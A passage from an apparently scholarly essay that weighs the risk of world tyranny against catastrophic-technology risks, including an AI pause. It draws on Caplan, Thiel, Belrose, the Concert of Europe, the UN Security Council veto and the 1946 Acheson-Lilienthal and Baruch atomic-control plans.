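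Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, worried that a future totalitarian regime might rule the whole world and be stable. Such a regime would not face some of the pressures that weakened earlier ones. Soviet and Chinese reformers had to compete with other countries and could see that those countries were richer. A world regime would have no foreign armies to fear, and its subjects could not compare it with a better-run country. Its rulers would still die, however, and a successor might relax the system as Deng did. Better surveillance would help the regime survive a change of leader, but it could not guarantee that the next leader wanted the same things.

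Caplan, quoted in Econlib (2008), gave a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He warned that people who turn to world government to deal with other global catastrophes could easily help bring about totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat. He acknowledged that the figure involved a good deal of guesswork. It also covers every route to a totalitarian world, including conquest, so it does not estimate how often a world government founded by consent would turn totalitarian.

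Kant expected a world despotism to decay into anarchy, whereas Caplan worried that it would endure. If Kant was right, the tyranny would at least be temporary, though it might end in civil war. But Kant wrote in 1795, before telephones or computers, and a government that can watch distant provinces continuously is less likely to lose control of them. Modern technology therefore makes Caplan's fear more plausible than it would have been then, although no government has yet tested this on a world scale.

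### Peter Thiel on fear of catastrophe

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance and data-analytics company Palantir, argues that a world tyranny would come to power through fear of catastrophe. He describes this in terms of the Antichrist, the false savior whom some Christians expect to rule the world before its end. In an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024, he discussed two novels from the early 1900s in which such a ruler takes over the world with hypnotic speeches. Thiel thought the novels lacked a plausible explanation for the takeover, and that the atomic bomb had since provided one. He argued that people who believe the alternative is total destruction will give up far more for "peace and safety", the Antichrist's slogan, than anyone would have in 1750.

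Thiel said a world state would be "a power with no check", with nowhere outside it. He expected very high taxes, since nobody could move away to avoid them, and compared the result to East Germany with no escape. He said a government determined to stop people from programming AI might also have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He thought people should worry about both catastrophe and world government, but much more about world government, because "no one's worried about it". According to The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?*, he had already suggested at Oxford in 2023 that "perhaps we should fear the one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon."

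Thiel has since applied the argument more directly to current policy. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes him telling the *New York Times* that one-world governance is people's "default political solution" to existential risks. In July 2026 Thiel and Sam Wolfe published an essay in the religious journal *First Things*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes the essay as arguing that climate activists and AI safety researchers are unwittingly building the treaties and coordinated AI moratoriums that a future tyrant would need. Thiel again presented AI regulation as a path to centralized control in lectures in Nashville that autumn, according to Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*. Much of this argument does not depend on theology, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours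 of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) called his earlier lectures "surprisingly libertarian".

Fear can make people accept drastic measures. Russell's ultimatum is an example, and Bostrom's surveillance proposal would be hard to imagine without the threat of mass death. But the years after 1945 were the best test so far of Thiel's mechanism, and they count against it. Fear of atomic war was widespread and world government was popular, yet no great power gave up its army, and fear strengthened national governments instead.

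Thiel is also wrong that nobody worries about a world tyranny. Kant did, and so have most advocates of a world state since. Even if people neglected the danger, that would be a reason to study it more, but it would not make the danger more likely.

Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. This is a reason to examine Thiel's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. A more substantial criticism in the same article is that Thiel's theory prevents debate, because if regulators are serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. Whether an AI treaty would help a tyrant depends on details of its design, such as who would command its inspectors and whether they would have an army.

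### Would an enforced AI pause lead to tyranny?

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a more specific version of the objection in September 2023, during an online debate about pausing AI development. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), she thought a global pause was very unlikely and would be bad if it happened, because enforcing it would take a global government and so greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. In a comment on September 21, she put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 percent if efforts to enforce a pause worked, compared with a 1 or 2 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend). She called the first figure a "ballpark", and both are personal estimates that she did not derive from data or a model.

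David Manheim, who also wrote *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, replied that Belrose's condition was far too vague. "Working" could mean that a new world body with military powers stopped the production of AI chips, or that states kept an ordinary treaty with inspections by several parties. Belrose answered on September 24 that she gave some probability to the ordinary treaty. But she thought global governance would very likely be necessary, and it accounted for most of the tyranny risk in her estimate.

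Belrose therefore agrees with the world federalists about enforcement but draws the opposite conclusion. If a treaty among rival states could enforce a pause, much of her case for the 30 to 40 percent would disappear.

Manheim thought nuclear weapons were a reassuring precedent. He wrote that opponents of nonproliferation had raised the same alarm, but that states had mostly contained the weapons without creating a world like that of Orwell's *1984*. Gerald Monroe, another participant, objected that the powerful states had built their own arsenals before restricting everyone else. This weakens the precedent considerably. The nonproliferation regime shows that inspecting weaker states need not lead to world tyranny, but it never had to force a great power to give up something it badly wanted.

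### Comparing the two risks

Suppose a world government would reduce the chance of catastrophe from *a* to *b* but add a chance *t* of lasting tyranny. Let *k* be how bad the tyranny would be relative to the catastrophe, so that *k* = 2 means twice as bad. Leaving other costs and benefits aside, the government is worth having only if the harm it adds is smaller than the harm it removes:

*kt* < *a* − *b*, or *k* < (*a* − *b*)/*t*.

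If it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 5 percent and brings a 10 percent chance of tyranny, the limit is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5. If the chance of tyranny is 30 percent, the limit falls to 0.5. Belrose's estimates give much lower limits, even if we generously assume that a pause would remove all the risk from misaligned AI.

| Assumptions | Risk of catastrophe | Added risk of tyranny | Worth having only if tyranny is less than |
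|---|---|---|---|
| World government | 20% to 5% | 10% | 1.5 times as bad |
| World government, higher tyranny risk | 20% to 5% | 30% | 0.5 times as bad |
| Belrose, most favorable to a pause | 2% to 0 | 30% | 0.07 times as bad |
| Belrose, least favorable to a pause | 1% to 0 | 40% | 0.025 times as bad |
| Her middle figure for tyranny, higher AI risk | 20% to 5% | 35% | 0.43 times as bad |
| Her higher figure for AI risk, low tyranny risk | 2% to 0 | 1% | 2 times as bad |

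By Belrose's figures, an enforced pause is worthwhile only if permanent tyranny is less than about a fifteenth as bad as an AI catastrophe. She regards permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe too, so her conclusion against a pause follows easily. But the last two rows show how much that conclusion depends on her figures. Someone who puts the risk from AI ten times higher than she does, or who thinks a treaty would bring only a small risk of tyranny, can use the same formula and favor a pause.

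The value of *k* depends mostly on how long the tyranny would last and how bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose tyranny takes away half of what makes life worth living. If it lasted for all of humanity's remaining time, it would be half as bad as extinction, and a world government with a 30 percent risk of tyranny would just break even in the second row. A tyranny lasting a tenth of that time would be one-twentieth as bad as extinction. A tyranny so cruel that most people would rather not exist could be worse than extinction. If civilization could recover from the catastrophe, as it could from the death of 15 percent of humanity, a permanent tyranny might be many times worse than the catastrophe. So it matters a lot whether Caplan is right that a world tyranny could last.

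### Divided powers, narrow mandates and the right to leave

Defenders of a world authority reply that a good constitution could keep the risk of tyranny low. Kant wrote that even "a race of devils" could organize a state if they were intelligent, by making their selfish aims check one another. Fang points out that Kant did not think separated powers were enough. A parliament may fail to supervise the executive or abuse its own power unless an alert public forces it to behave.

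How well divided powers protect against tyranny depends on whether one body can be captured without the others. If a world government needed the consent of three bodies to act, and a would-be tyrant had an independent 20 percent chance of capturing each, the chance of capturing all three would be 0.8 percent. If one political party could win all three together, the chance might be close to 20 percent.

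Another possible safeguard is to give the authority a narrow mandate. Thiel dismissed the idea that decisions could stay at the lowest possible level, since a city like Palo Alto cannot decide how to control nuclear weapons. That is no reason to move schools or ordinary policing to the top as well, though he is right about nuclear weapons. But a mandate restrains an authority only while somebody else can enforce it, and nobody could enforce one against a world state that held all the nuclear weapons. Limits on an authority's means, such as having no army and a budget that its members can cut, are therefore much more dependable than limits on what it may decide.

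A right of withdrawal lets states, and sometimes their citizens, leave. It is credible only if members keep enough force to leave against the authority's wishes, which rules out a full monopoly of force. The right also makes breakout easier. Suppose a world state without this right leaves a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and a 10 percent risk of tyranny, while a looser union leaves a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a 2 percent risk of tyranny. The union is better if tyranny is more than about 0.6 times as bad as catastrophe. So someone who expects the world state to prevent more catastrophes can still reasonably prefer the union.

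### When the technology itself produces a tyrant

The comparison so far has assumed that only a world authority would bring tyranny. But Bostrom's case for a singleton includes the danger that one state or group will gain a decisive technological lead and use it against everyone else. If that could happen, leaving the technology uncontrolled also risks tyranny, and *t* should include only the difference between the two risks. If the chance of tyranny is 10 percent under a world government and 8 percent without one, *t* is 2 percentage points, and the limit in the first row of the table rises from 1.5 to 7.5. If tyranny were more likely without a world government than with one, a world government would reduce both dangers.

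This is the best reply to Belrose and Thiel, but it helps only if the authority does not use the technology it took from others to become a tyrant itself. An authority that prevents everyone, including itself, from building a weapon is much safer in this respect than one that keeps a monopoly on it. Thiel also argues that restraint could produce tyranny because people in a society without growth would fight over a fixed amount of wealth and turn to autocrats. That is a serious objection to halting technology in general, but a ban on one kind of weapon would hardly stop economic growth. A long ban on advanced AI would be harder to defend against this objection because it might prevent a great deal of growth.

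### What still applies to a limited authority

Most of the objection would not apply to a limited-purpose authority that inspected one technology and had no army or power to tax. It could not massacre anyone, and people could still move to a better-governed country. States would keep their own armies and could overrule the authority or leave it. It could not make itself permanent if the great powers opposed it.

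Some of the objection would remain. If the authority banned something safe, no country could lawfully prove it wrong by trying, so within the authority's field countries would still lose the chance to learn from each other's examples. Fang's point about remoteness might apply more strongly, because very few voters follow the work of a technical agency. And if states later gave the authority enough force to coerce a great power, nearly all the other objections would return.

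The risk of tyranny would also depend on how far the authority's inspectors needed to reach. Monroe argued that AI with human-level abilities needs so much hardware that it could run only in large data centers at known addresses, where officials could check which models were running and who was paying for them. If so, inspectors could leave homes and ordinary offices alone. But Belrose expected training hardware to keep getting cheaper and smaller, which would make a pause harder to enforce each year. If she is right, an authority that began by inspecting a few hundred buildings would eventually have to either monitor ordinary people's computers or let the ban fail.

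## Great-power concerts: enforcement without an authority above the powers

People who fear a world government may still want somebody to police dangerous technology, and the great powers already have the means to do it. In a concert, they manage security by consulting one another, with no authority above them. Europe's great powers formed one in 1815, and the founders of the United Nations wrote a version into international law in 1945.

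### What makes a concert

Humphreys (2017), in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, describes an idealized concert as an arrangement among great powers that recognize one another's status and want wars among themselves to be rarer and less severe. They accommodate some of each other's competing interests but still compete over the rest, and war remains possible.

A concert includes the states most likely to fight one another, unlike an alliance, which has a particular enemy. Collective security, as the international lawyer Kolb defines it, obliges all members to join in defeating any aggressor. Members of a concert have no such duty and decide case by case. Jervis, in *From Balance to Concert* (1985), explains that states in a balance of power hold back because others would stop them. In a concert they also pass up gains they could get away with, because they expect the others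 to do the same.

Hedley Bull gave the general case for great-power concerts in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He thought great powers contribute to order partly by managing their relations with one another, which includes preserving a balance, controlling crises and limiting wars. They also use their superiority over other states to give world affairs some direction. He thought other states must accept this role as legitimate. Great powers can direct weak states mainly through strength, but they need one another's consent to manage their own relations because each is able to refuse.

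### Europe after 1815

Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia, the four main victors over Napoleon, founded the Concert of Europe. Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, traces their special status to a secret clause in a treaty of May 1814, which reserved the settlement of Europe to them. In November 1815 they agreed to meet periodically. Historians generally recognize 26 congresses and conferences before the First World War. The Concert had no permanent staff and hardly any written procedures.

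The Concert of Europe's central rule was that no power should change Europe's borders without at least consulting the others. The powers often reinforced this by promising not to seek gains for themselves. When Britain, France and Russia combined to force Turkey to free Greece, each promised to seek no territory, exclusive influence or special trading rights for itself. All five powers made a similar promise about Belgium after it revolted against Dutch rule in 1830. Jervis concedes that such promises may have become a ritual, but thinks governments could not break them lightly.

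The victors treated France, the most dissatisfied power, with unusual care. They occupied part of the country and charged it an indemnity, but in 1818 they ended the occupation and admitted France as the fifth member of the concert. They could do this because they blamed the wars on revolutionary France, and the restored French monarchy feared revolution as much as they did. Humiliating the monarchy might have brought the revolutionaries back.

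The members soon disagreed about revolutions elsewhere. At Troppau in 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to reverse any revolution that threatened other states. Britain refused to accept this as a general rule, but Austria invaded Naples the next year and restored the old regime. The powers never settled whether they had such a right, but they continued to cooperate on other issues.

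### The crises of 1840 and 1853

Mehemet Ali governed Egypt, nominally for the Ottoman sultan, and had conquered Syria. In July 1840 Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia ordered him to leave northern Syria or face military intervention. France was his patron, and much of the French public demanded war. According to Rendall's *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe* (2006), French Prime Minister Thiers began an arms build-up in the hope of negotiating from strength, and in October the British prime minister threatened war. King Louis-Philippe would not risk "a struggle of one against four" and forced Thiers out. The next year France joined the other four powers in a convention on the Turkish straits, which ended its isolation.

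Four states with no authority above them made a great power back down. This is evidence against premise 4 if "a power superior to every state" has to mean a government. But the four asked fairly little of France, which had to abandon a client rather than a weapon it considered vital. French ministers also expected to lose a war. If France had had nuclear weapons, the other four might have been much more cautious.

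In 1853 Russia claimed a right to protect Orthodox Christians in the Ottoman Empire and occupied two Ottoman provinces on the Danube. Following the Concert's usual procedure, representatives of the other four powers met in Vienna and drafted a compromise, which Russia accepted. The Ottoman government insisted on changes, Russia rejected them, and by the autumn the two were at war. Britain and France joined the Ottoman side in March 1854, even though they had helped draft the compromise that the Ottomans refused to accept as written.

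Lascurettes thinks the Concert was already failing. The revolutions of 1848 had removed the last of its founders. Their successors had less experience working together and more need to please the public at home. Rendall points out that the balance of power had not shifted much, so he blames the war largely on the choices and domestic politics of particular governments.

The peace treaty of 1856 is a useful case for arms control because it forbade Russia to keep a fleet on the Black Sea. The restriction lasted fourteen years. In 1870, while France was losing a war with Prussia, Russia announced that it would no longer comply. The other powers met in London and declared that no state could release itself from a treaty without the consent of the rest, but they agreed to lift the restriction.

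### What kept the peace?

No two great powers fought each other between 1815 and 1854. At the modern average of about two great-power wars per century, a gap that long would occur by chance almost half the time. At six per century, a cautious count for the eighteenth century, it would occur about one time in ten. The peace was probably not just luck, but it does not show what role the Concert played.

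*The Concert of Europe* (Elrod 1976) attributes the Concert's success to its procedures and assumptions. As long as the Concert worked, each great power could trust the others to respect its rights and self-esteem. Lascurettes quotes Elrod's argument that the powers still agreed on the need for peace after they split over revolution.

Jervis emphasizes the incentives created by a long war against a would-be conqueror. The victors fear another such war, and fear that their old enemy will exploit any quarrel among them. If one member cheats another, the rest have a reason to help the victim. Such help can halve the trust that a Stag Hunt requires. If mutual restraint is worth 4, arming alone 3, mutual arming 2 and being cheated 1, holding back is the better choice only when the other side is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If help raises the value of being cheated to 1.5 and lowers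 that of arming alone to 2.5, the threshold falls to 25 percent. This protection requires at least three strong members. Jervis thinks the lack of it was one reason why cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union collapsed so quickly after 1945.

Frequent meetings helped too. Governments often gave up the advantage of surprise by telling the others what they planned, which let them find out how the others would react while they could still stop.

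Jennifer Mitzen argues in *Power in Concert* (2013) that meetings also changed what states felt free to do. A government that had publicly committed itself before its peers expected them to hold it to its word. Buzan and Lawson write in a review of the book that, in her account, these forums encouraged self-restraint and gave the powers a sense of general interests. Mitzen thinks states can govern jointly in this way without an authority above them, though she grants that this does not always work.

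Sceptics give most of the credit to power and self-interest. Slantchev (2005) argues in *Territory and Commitment* that the settlement of 1815 enforced itself because it satisfied the strongest states, and any serious attempt to change it would have hurt states able to fight back. Lindley quotes Korina Kagan's harsher conclusion, from a study of the Greek crisis, that the Concert no longer supports the view that institutions restrain states on security matters. Lindley himself stands between the optimists and the pessimists.

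Rendall's evidence from Russian archives makes it hard to attribute Russia's restraint to a single cause. In 1829 Russian troops were approaching Constantinople, and Russia's leaders expected no immediate resistance from the other powers. They stopped partly because they feared a hostile coalition in the long run and partly because they preferred a weak Ottoman Empire to whatever might replace it. In 1821, Tsar Alexander had held back from war with Turkey largely to preserve unity among the powers, which is closer to what Elrod would expect. The balance of power seems to have limited what states could safely attempt, while the Concert helped governments that were mostly satisfied to stay within those limits. If so, a new concert would not by itself persuade a great power to give up a technology it badly wanted.

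### The Security Council and the veto

Franklin Roosevelt used the Concert as a guide in planning the United Nations, according to Lascurettes. The UN Charter forbids all members to attack one another and lets the Security Council respond with sanctions or force. But Britain, China, France, Russia (originally the Soviet Union) and the United States are permanent members, and any of them can veto such a response.

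The voting rule came from an American proposal at the Yalta conference, reproduced in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)* (1945). Substantive decisions would need seven of the Council's eleven votes, including those of all the permanent members. A member involved in a dispute would have to abstain when the Council recommended a peaceful settlement, but it could still vote on sanctions and force, so a permanent member can veto their use against itself.

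Smaller states understood this and objected at the 1945 San Francisco conference, which completed the Charter. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable from Australia's delegation, reported that New Zealand had asked the four sponsoring governments exactly which decisions the veto covered, and that only Britain had answered. The great powers eventually agreed that none of them could veto discussion of a dispute. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) treats this limit as half of the bargain, because it made the UN a forum for persuasion. The great powers would not compromise on enforcement. In a statement reprinted in the UN's record of Council practice, the sponsors argued that nobody could expect the permanent members to accept a duty to act in so serious a matter after a decision they had opposed. The American delegate Tom Connally ripped up a draft of the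 Charter and told the smaller states that they would be doing the same if they defeated the veto.

The Council can therefore treat the same offense in opposite ways. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council authorized a coalition to drive the Iraqis out. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia vetoed even a resolution that deplored the invasion. Johnstone (2024) observes that the UN's structure makes it impossible to authorize military action against a permanent member, so the failure over Ukraine followed from the UN's design. The veto has also protected permanent members' allies. Franck, in *Recourse to Force*, writes that the veto froze collective security during the Cold War. In 1950 the Council called on members to help South Korea, a step that McDougal and Gardner, in *The Veto and the Charter*, considered the first of its kind in history. The Council could do so only because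 the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings.

The founders of the UN accepted much of premise 4. They thought that forcing a great power to obey would mean a world war and that no organization they could create would change this, so they designed the UN not to try. Without the veto, a majority of the Security Council could vote to expel Russian troops from Ukraine, but somebody would still have to fight a nuclear power. The veto blocks only action by the Council. Many states imposed sanctions on Russia and armed Ukraine without the Council's permission, which increased Russia's losses but did not end the invasion.

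Lascurettes thinks an informal concert has an advantage because no member holds a formal veto. At the Congress of Vienna, Prussia wanted all of Saxony, and the other powers pressed it into accepting about half. With a formal veto, Prussia could have blocked the settlement. The advantage is real, but in this case the pressure worked on the weakest of the great powers, after its Russian ally had lost interest in the matter.

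### Proposals for a new concert

*The New Concert of Powers* (Haass and Kupchan, 2021), the most prominent recent plan, proposes a standing group of China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. Its members would consult continuously but take no binding decisions, so nobody would need a veto, and the Security Council would stay as it is. Each member could still act alone when it thought its vital interests were at stake. Such a body could help powers that distrust one another but want to restrain a technology, although it could not stop a power that considered the technology a vital interest.

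Stewart Patrick, their colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the proposal "seductive but ultimately unpersuasive". Less than a year after they published it, Russia, one of the six proposed members, invaded Ukraine. They had hoped a concert would uphold respect for existing borders, a norm Russia plainly did not share, though supporters can fairly say that no concert existed to prevent the invasion. Writing in 2015, after Russia had annexed Crimea, Rynning thought it more urgent to rescue cooperation among the Western powers. Western cooperation would be easier to achieve, but it would leave out the rivals whose weapons are the problem.

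Kupchan's forthcoming book develops the idea into a "concert system", a network of high-level coordinating councils, according to Georgetown University's *The global order is breaking down, but what comes next?* Harald Mueller, in *The Concert of Europe*, argues for renewed cooperation on the older model because existing institutions have not stopped a rivalry that could end in nuclear war.

Choosing members is harder than it was in 1815. A study group that includes Lascurettes scored countries on eight measures, such as population and military spending, and arrived at concerts of ten, thirteen or seventeen members. Its list of ten includes Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. That list and Haass and Kupchan's list of six both omit Britain, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons. A concert to control one technology would do better to start with the states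 that can build it.

Timing is also a difficulty, because a concert to control a dangerous technology would need to form before the disaster. Jervis found only three concerts in modern history, beginning in 1815, 1919 and 1945. All three followed a war against a would-be conqueror, and the last two ended within about a year. Humphreys objects that Jervis builds this origin into his definition, which rules out creating a concert to prevent a war. That is a fair objection to the definition, but nobody has yet provided a clear example of a concert that formed without such a war.

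### Outsiders and members

A concert can do a good deal to keep a dangerous technology from states outside it. Its members can jointly withhold materials, impose sanctions and threaten force, as the superpowers partly did when they cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. Against one of their own they can do much less, and a simple comparison shows why. Let *H* be the harm the others expect from the technology, *w* the chance that coercion leads to war and *W* the cost of that war. If coercion would otherwise succeed, it is worth attempting only when

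*wW* < *H*.

Suppose *H* is 50 and *w* is 10 percent. War with a small state might do harm of 20, so the expected harm from coercing it is 2. War with a nuclear power might do harm of 1,000, so the expected harm is 100, which is more than *H*, and the others will probably let it go ahead. But if they expected the technology to do harm of 200, coercing even a great power would be worthwhile, and their threat might be believable enough to deter it. So enforcement against great powers is possible in principle. However, a government building the technology presumably thinks it much less dangerous than its rivals do, and may think they are bluffing.

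Critics accurately describe such an arrangement as a cartel of the powerful. Koechler complains that the UN's founders proclaimed equal rights for all nations while exempting themselves. The Concert of Europe often served its members at the expense of others, such as the Neapolitans. But small states also benefited. Lascurettes reports that no European state disappeared between 1815 and 1859, though this overlooks the free city of Cracow, which Austria annexed in 1846 with the agreement of Prussia and Russia.

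Outsiders can benefit from a ban on a catastrophic technology even if they had no part in writing it. Their exclusion is harder to justify when members forbid others to build what they keep for themselves. Excluded states then have a grievance as well as a security motive to cheat, and other governments have less reason to help catch them. A concert that also gave up the technology would be easier to defend and probably easier to enforce, but its members would have to restrain one another, and concerts are least reliable at that.

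Another criticism is that concerts break down when their members disagree most. The crisis of 1840 is a partial exception, since the Concert survived a bitter disagreement. But Jervis expects concerts to decay even without a great crisis, because memories of the last war fade and each member comes to believe that it has sacrificed more than the others. Success can also make members careless. In the 1840s, British and French leaders each assumed that the other needed their friendship too much to break it over influence in Spain, and both were wrong.

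Quarrels among members can also weaken enforcement against outsiders. In 2006 the Security Council voted unanimously for sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test. In March 2024 Russia, which was fighting in Ukraine and buying North Korean shells, used its veto to end the work of the experts who monitored those sanctions.

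## Authorities limited to one technology

The UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea lost their mandate when the great powers disagreed about renewing it. A permanent organization with its own staff and legal powers might survive a similar disagreement. Such an organization would be a limited-purpose authority if it had binding powers over one technology or material but no general power to govern.

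The theory behind such bodies comes largely from David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist who worked in Britain. In *A Working Peace System* (1943), he rejected the federalists' plan of starting with a constitution. He wanted states to create separate agencies for tasks such as shipping and aviation, and to give each agency only the powers and members that its task required. According to this view, called functionalism, states can hand over sovereignty one task at a time. Mitrany hoped people would come to trust agencies that served them well, and that war would make less and less sense between countries that shared many agencies.

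Such bodies existed before the theory did. The 1856 Treaty of Paris, which barred Russia from keeping a fleet in the Black Sea, also created a commission to clear the mouth of the Danube. Its founders expected to need it for two years, but it lasted about eighty. The commission levied tolls, fined ships and policed its stretch of the river.

Mitrany's argument works best for services that everyone wants. Every trading country gains from a navigable river, but a country may gain even more by secretly keeping a weapon that the others have given up. The most ambitious attempt to design an authority that could deal with this incentive to cheat came in 1946.

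### Owning the dangerous plants

That January, the US secretary of state asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study atomic control. The committee's five consultants included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and were chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run every dangerous part of the industry. Their plan became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

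The consultants had first tried to design an inspection system, but they concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Their main reason was political. As long as rival countries ran plants that could also serve a weapons program, each would suspect the others of cheating, and the consultants thought no inspectors could cope with that much suspicion. The technology made this worse, because the steps toward a power plant and the steps toward a bomb are nearly the same until late in the process. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that many proposals for international control began from this dual nature of nuclear energy. If countries may run such plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to show that somebody is misusing a lawful plant. By one estimate, a single plant enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would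 have to check on people as well as instruments.

Barnard and colleagues also doubted that able scientists would want work as dreary as inspection. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind and could not recognize a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Americans would resent foreigners prying into their industries as much as anyone else would.

International ownership makes violations much easier to recognize. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is illegal, whatever the owner plans to do with the ore. Suppose countries own a hundred plants, and one plant is secretly supplying a weapons program. If inspectors catch a cheating plant 90 percent of the time and wrongly accuse an honest one 5 percent of the time, they can expect about five false alarms for each real one. Governments would soon doubt the alarms. If no country may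 own such a plant, inspectors can prove a violation just by finding one.

The plan depended on controlling uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants believed that rich ores occurred in relatively few places, but prospectors later found that uranium was much more common than people thought in 1946. The consultants also saw no prospect of reproducing on earth the fusion reactions that power the sun. The United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Control of uranium would still have been enough to prevent this, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off.

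The Authority would have a monopoly on uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. Countries could keep small research reactors, medical uses, and power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would mix with other material to make it useless for bombs. The consultants estimated that a country diverting fuel from such a power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. But only the Authority's reactors could produce this fuel, so the Authority would have to generate about half the world's atomic power, which would make it a very large business as well as a security agency.

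### Seizure as a warning

The Authority would have almost no force of its own. Barnard and colleagues accepted that it could not defend a plant against the country around it, and that a UN guard would be little more than a token. They wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had a large advantage. A government that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its intentions at once, and other governments could then take over the plants on theirs.

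How much this would protect the others depends on time. Let *B* be the number of months between seizing a plant and having a bomb, *s* the months that a cheat saves by preparing in secret, and *r* the months that the others take to agree and act. They can stop the cheat with conventional weapons only if

*r* < *B* − *s*.

If the others build bombs in their own plants instead, the cheat has a monopoly for *r* + *s* months. With *B* at 12, if the cheat has not prepared in secret and the others respond within one month, they have eleven months to attack. If they don't attack, the monopoly lasts one month. If secret preparation has saved the cheat eight months and the others take three to respond, they have only one month to attack, and the monopoly could last eleven.

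*The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that the consultants also had about a year's warning in mind. One of them imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" sending soldiers to drive the Authority's staff out of a plant. The other members would then go to war with ordinary weapons, starting by bombing the plant. So the consultants relied on force, but it would come from national armies.

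The plan spread the plants to give everyone a clear warning, but this had the serious drawback of bringing many more countries close to a bomb. In 1946 a country without an atomic industry needed several years to build a bomb, but one that could seize a finished plant might need only twelve months.

### The demand for certainty

In the 1946 memorandum where they called even 99 percent effective inspection "no guarantee", the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted effective sanctions as well as a warning. The veto would probably prevent the UN from applying sanctions, so they expected that the other states would have to agree on a response outside the UN. They considered a world state the final solution, though apparently unattainable for the time being.

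Despite sounding unwilling to accept anything short of certainty, the same memorandum urged "every effort" to establish international control because the alternative was an arms race. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were in less of a hurry than the consultants, partly because they expected the American monopoly to last. They thought another great power would need five to seven years to build a bomb with help obtaining specialized equipment, and fifteen to twenty without it. The Soviet Union, which had spies inside the American project, tested one in 1949.

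### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of June 14, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the international authority but added punishment. He listed five offenses, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the authority's work, and called for penalties as swift and certain as possible. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

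According to Wu, Acheson's committee and the consultants unanimously opposed the penalties as unworkable in the politics of the time. Baruch complained that without penalties the plan was only a warning device. Lilienthal agreed, but thought absolute security was impossible. Baruch had hoped to propose abolishing all weapons, but Secretary of State James Byrnes had refused. Wu suggests that Baruch may have insisted on penalties partly because he had lost that larger aim.

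Removing the veto would have changed less than Baruch supposed, since other great powers would still have had to choose to fight a country that violated the treaty. The UN Charter already allowed them to do so in self-defense, and the American delegation suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" broadly enough to include some preparations for an atomic attack. A Council vote might have persuaded hesitant countries to help, but this was a modest gain for a demand that Moscow was almost certain to reject.

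### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later. He proposed a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require countries to destroy all existing bombs within three months. His plan would keep the veto and have each country pass its own laws against violations, while a committee worked out how to ensure compliance.

The two plans put the same steps in opposite order, so each government was asking the other to take the larger risk first. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone had set up an inspection system. OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, adds that the United States found the bomb harder to give up because it was rapidly demobilizing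 its conventional forces and feared the Soviet troops in Europe.

The Soviet position moved slightly that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In November Molotov proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, inside the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. The proposal answered the complaint that Moscow opposed all verification, but it left nuclear plants under national control, and the American consultants thought no inspectors could police that arrangement.

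At the end of December 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, which sent the matter back for more study. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the Commission's reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its vote was not binding. The talks ended in November 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test.

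### Could they have agreed?

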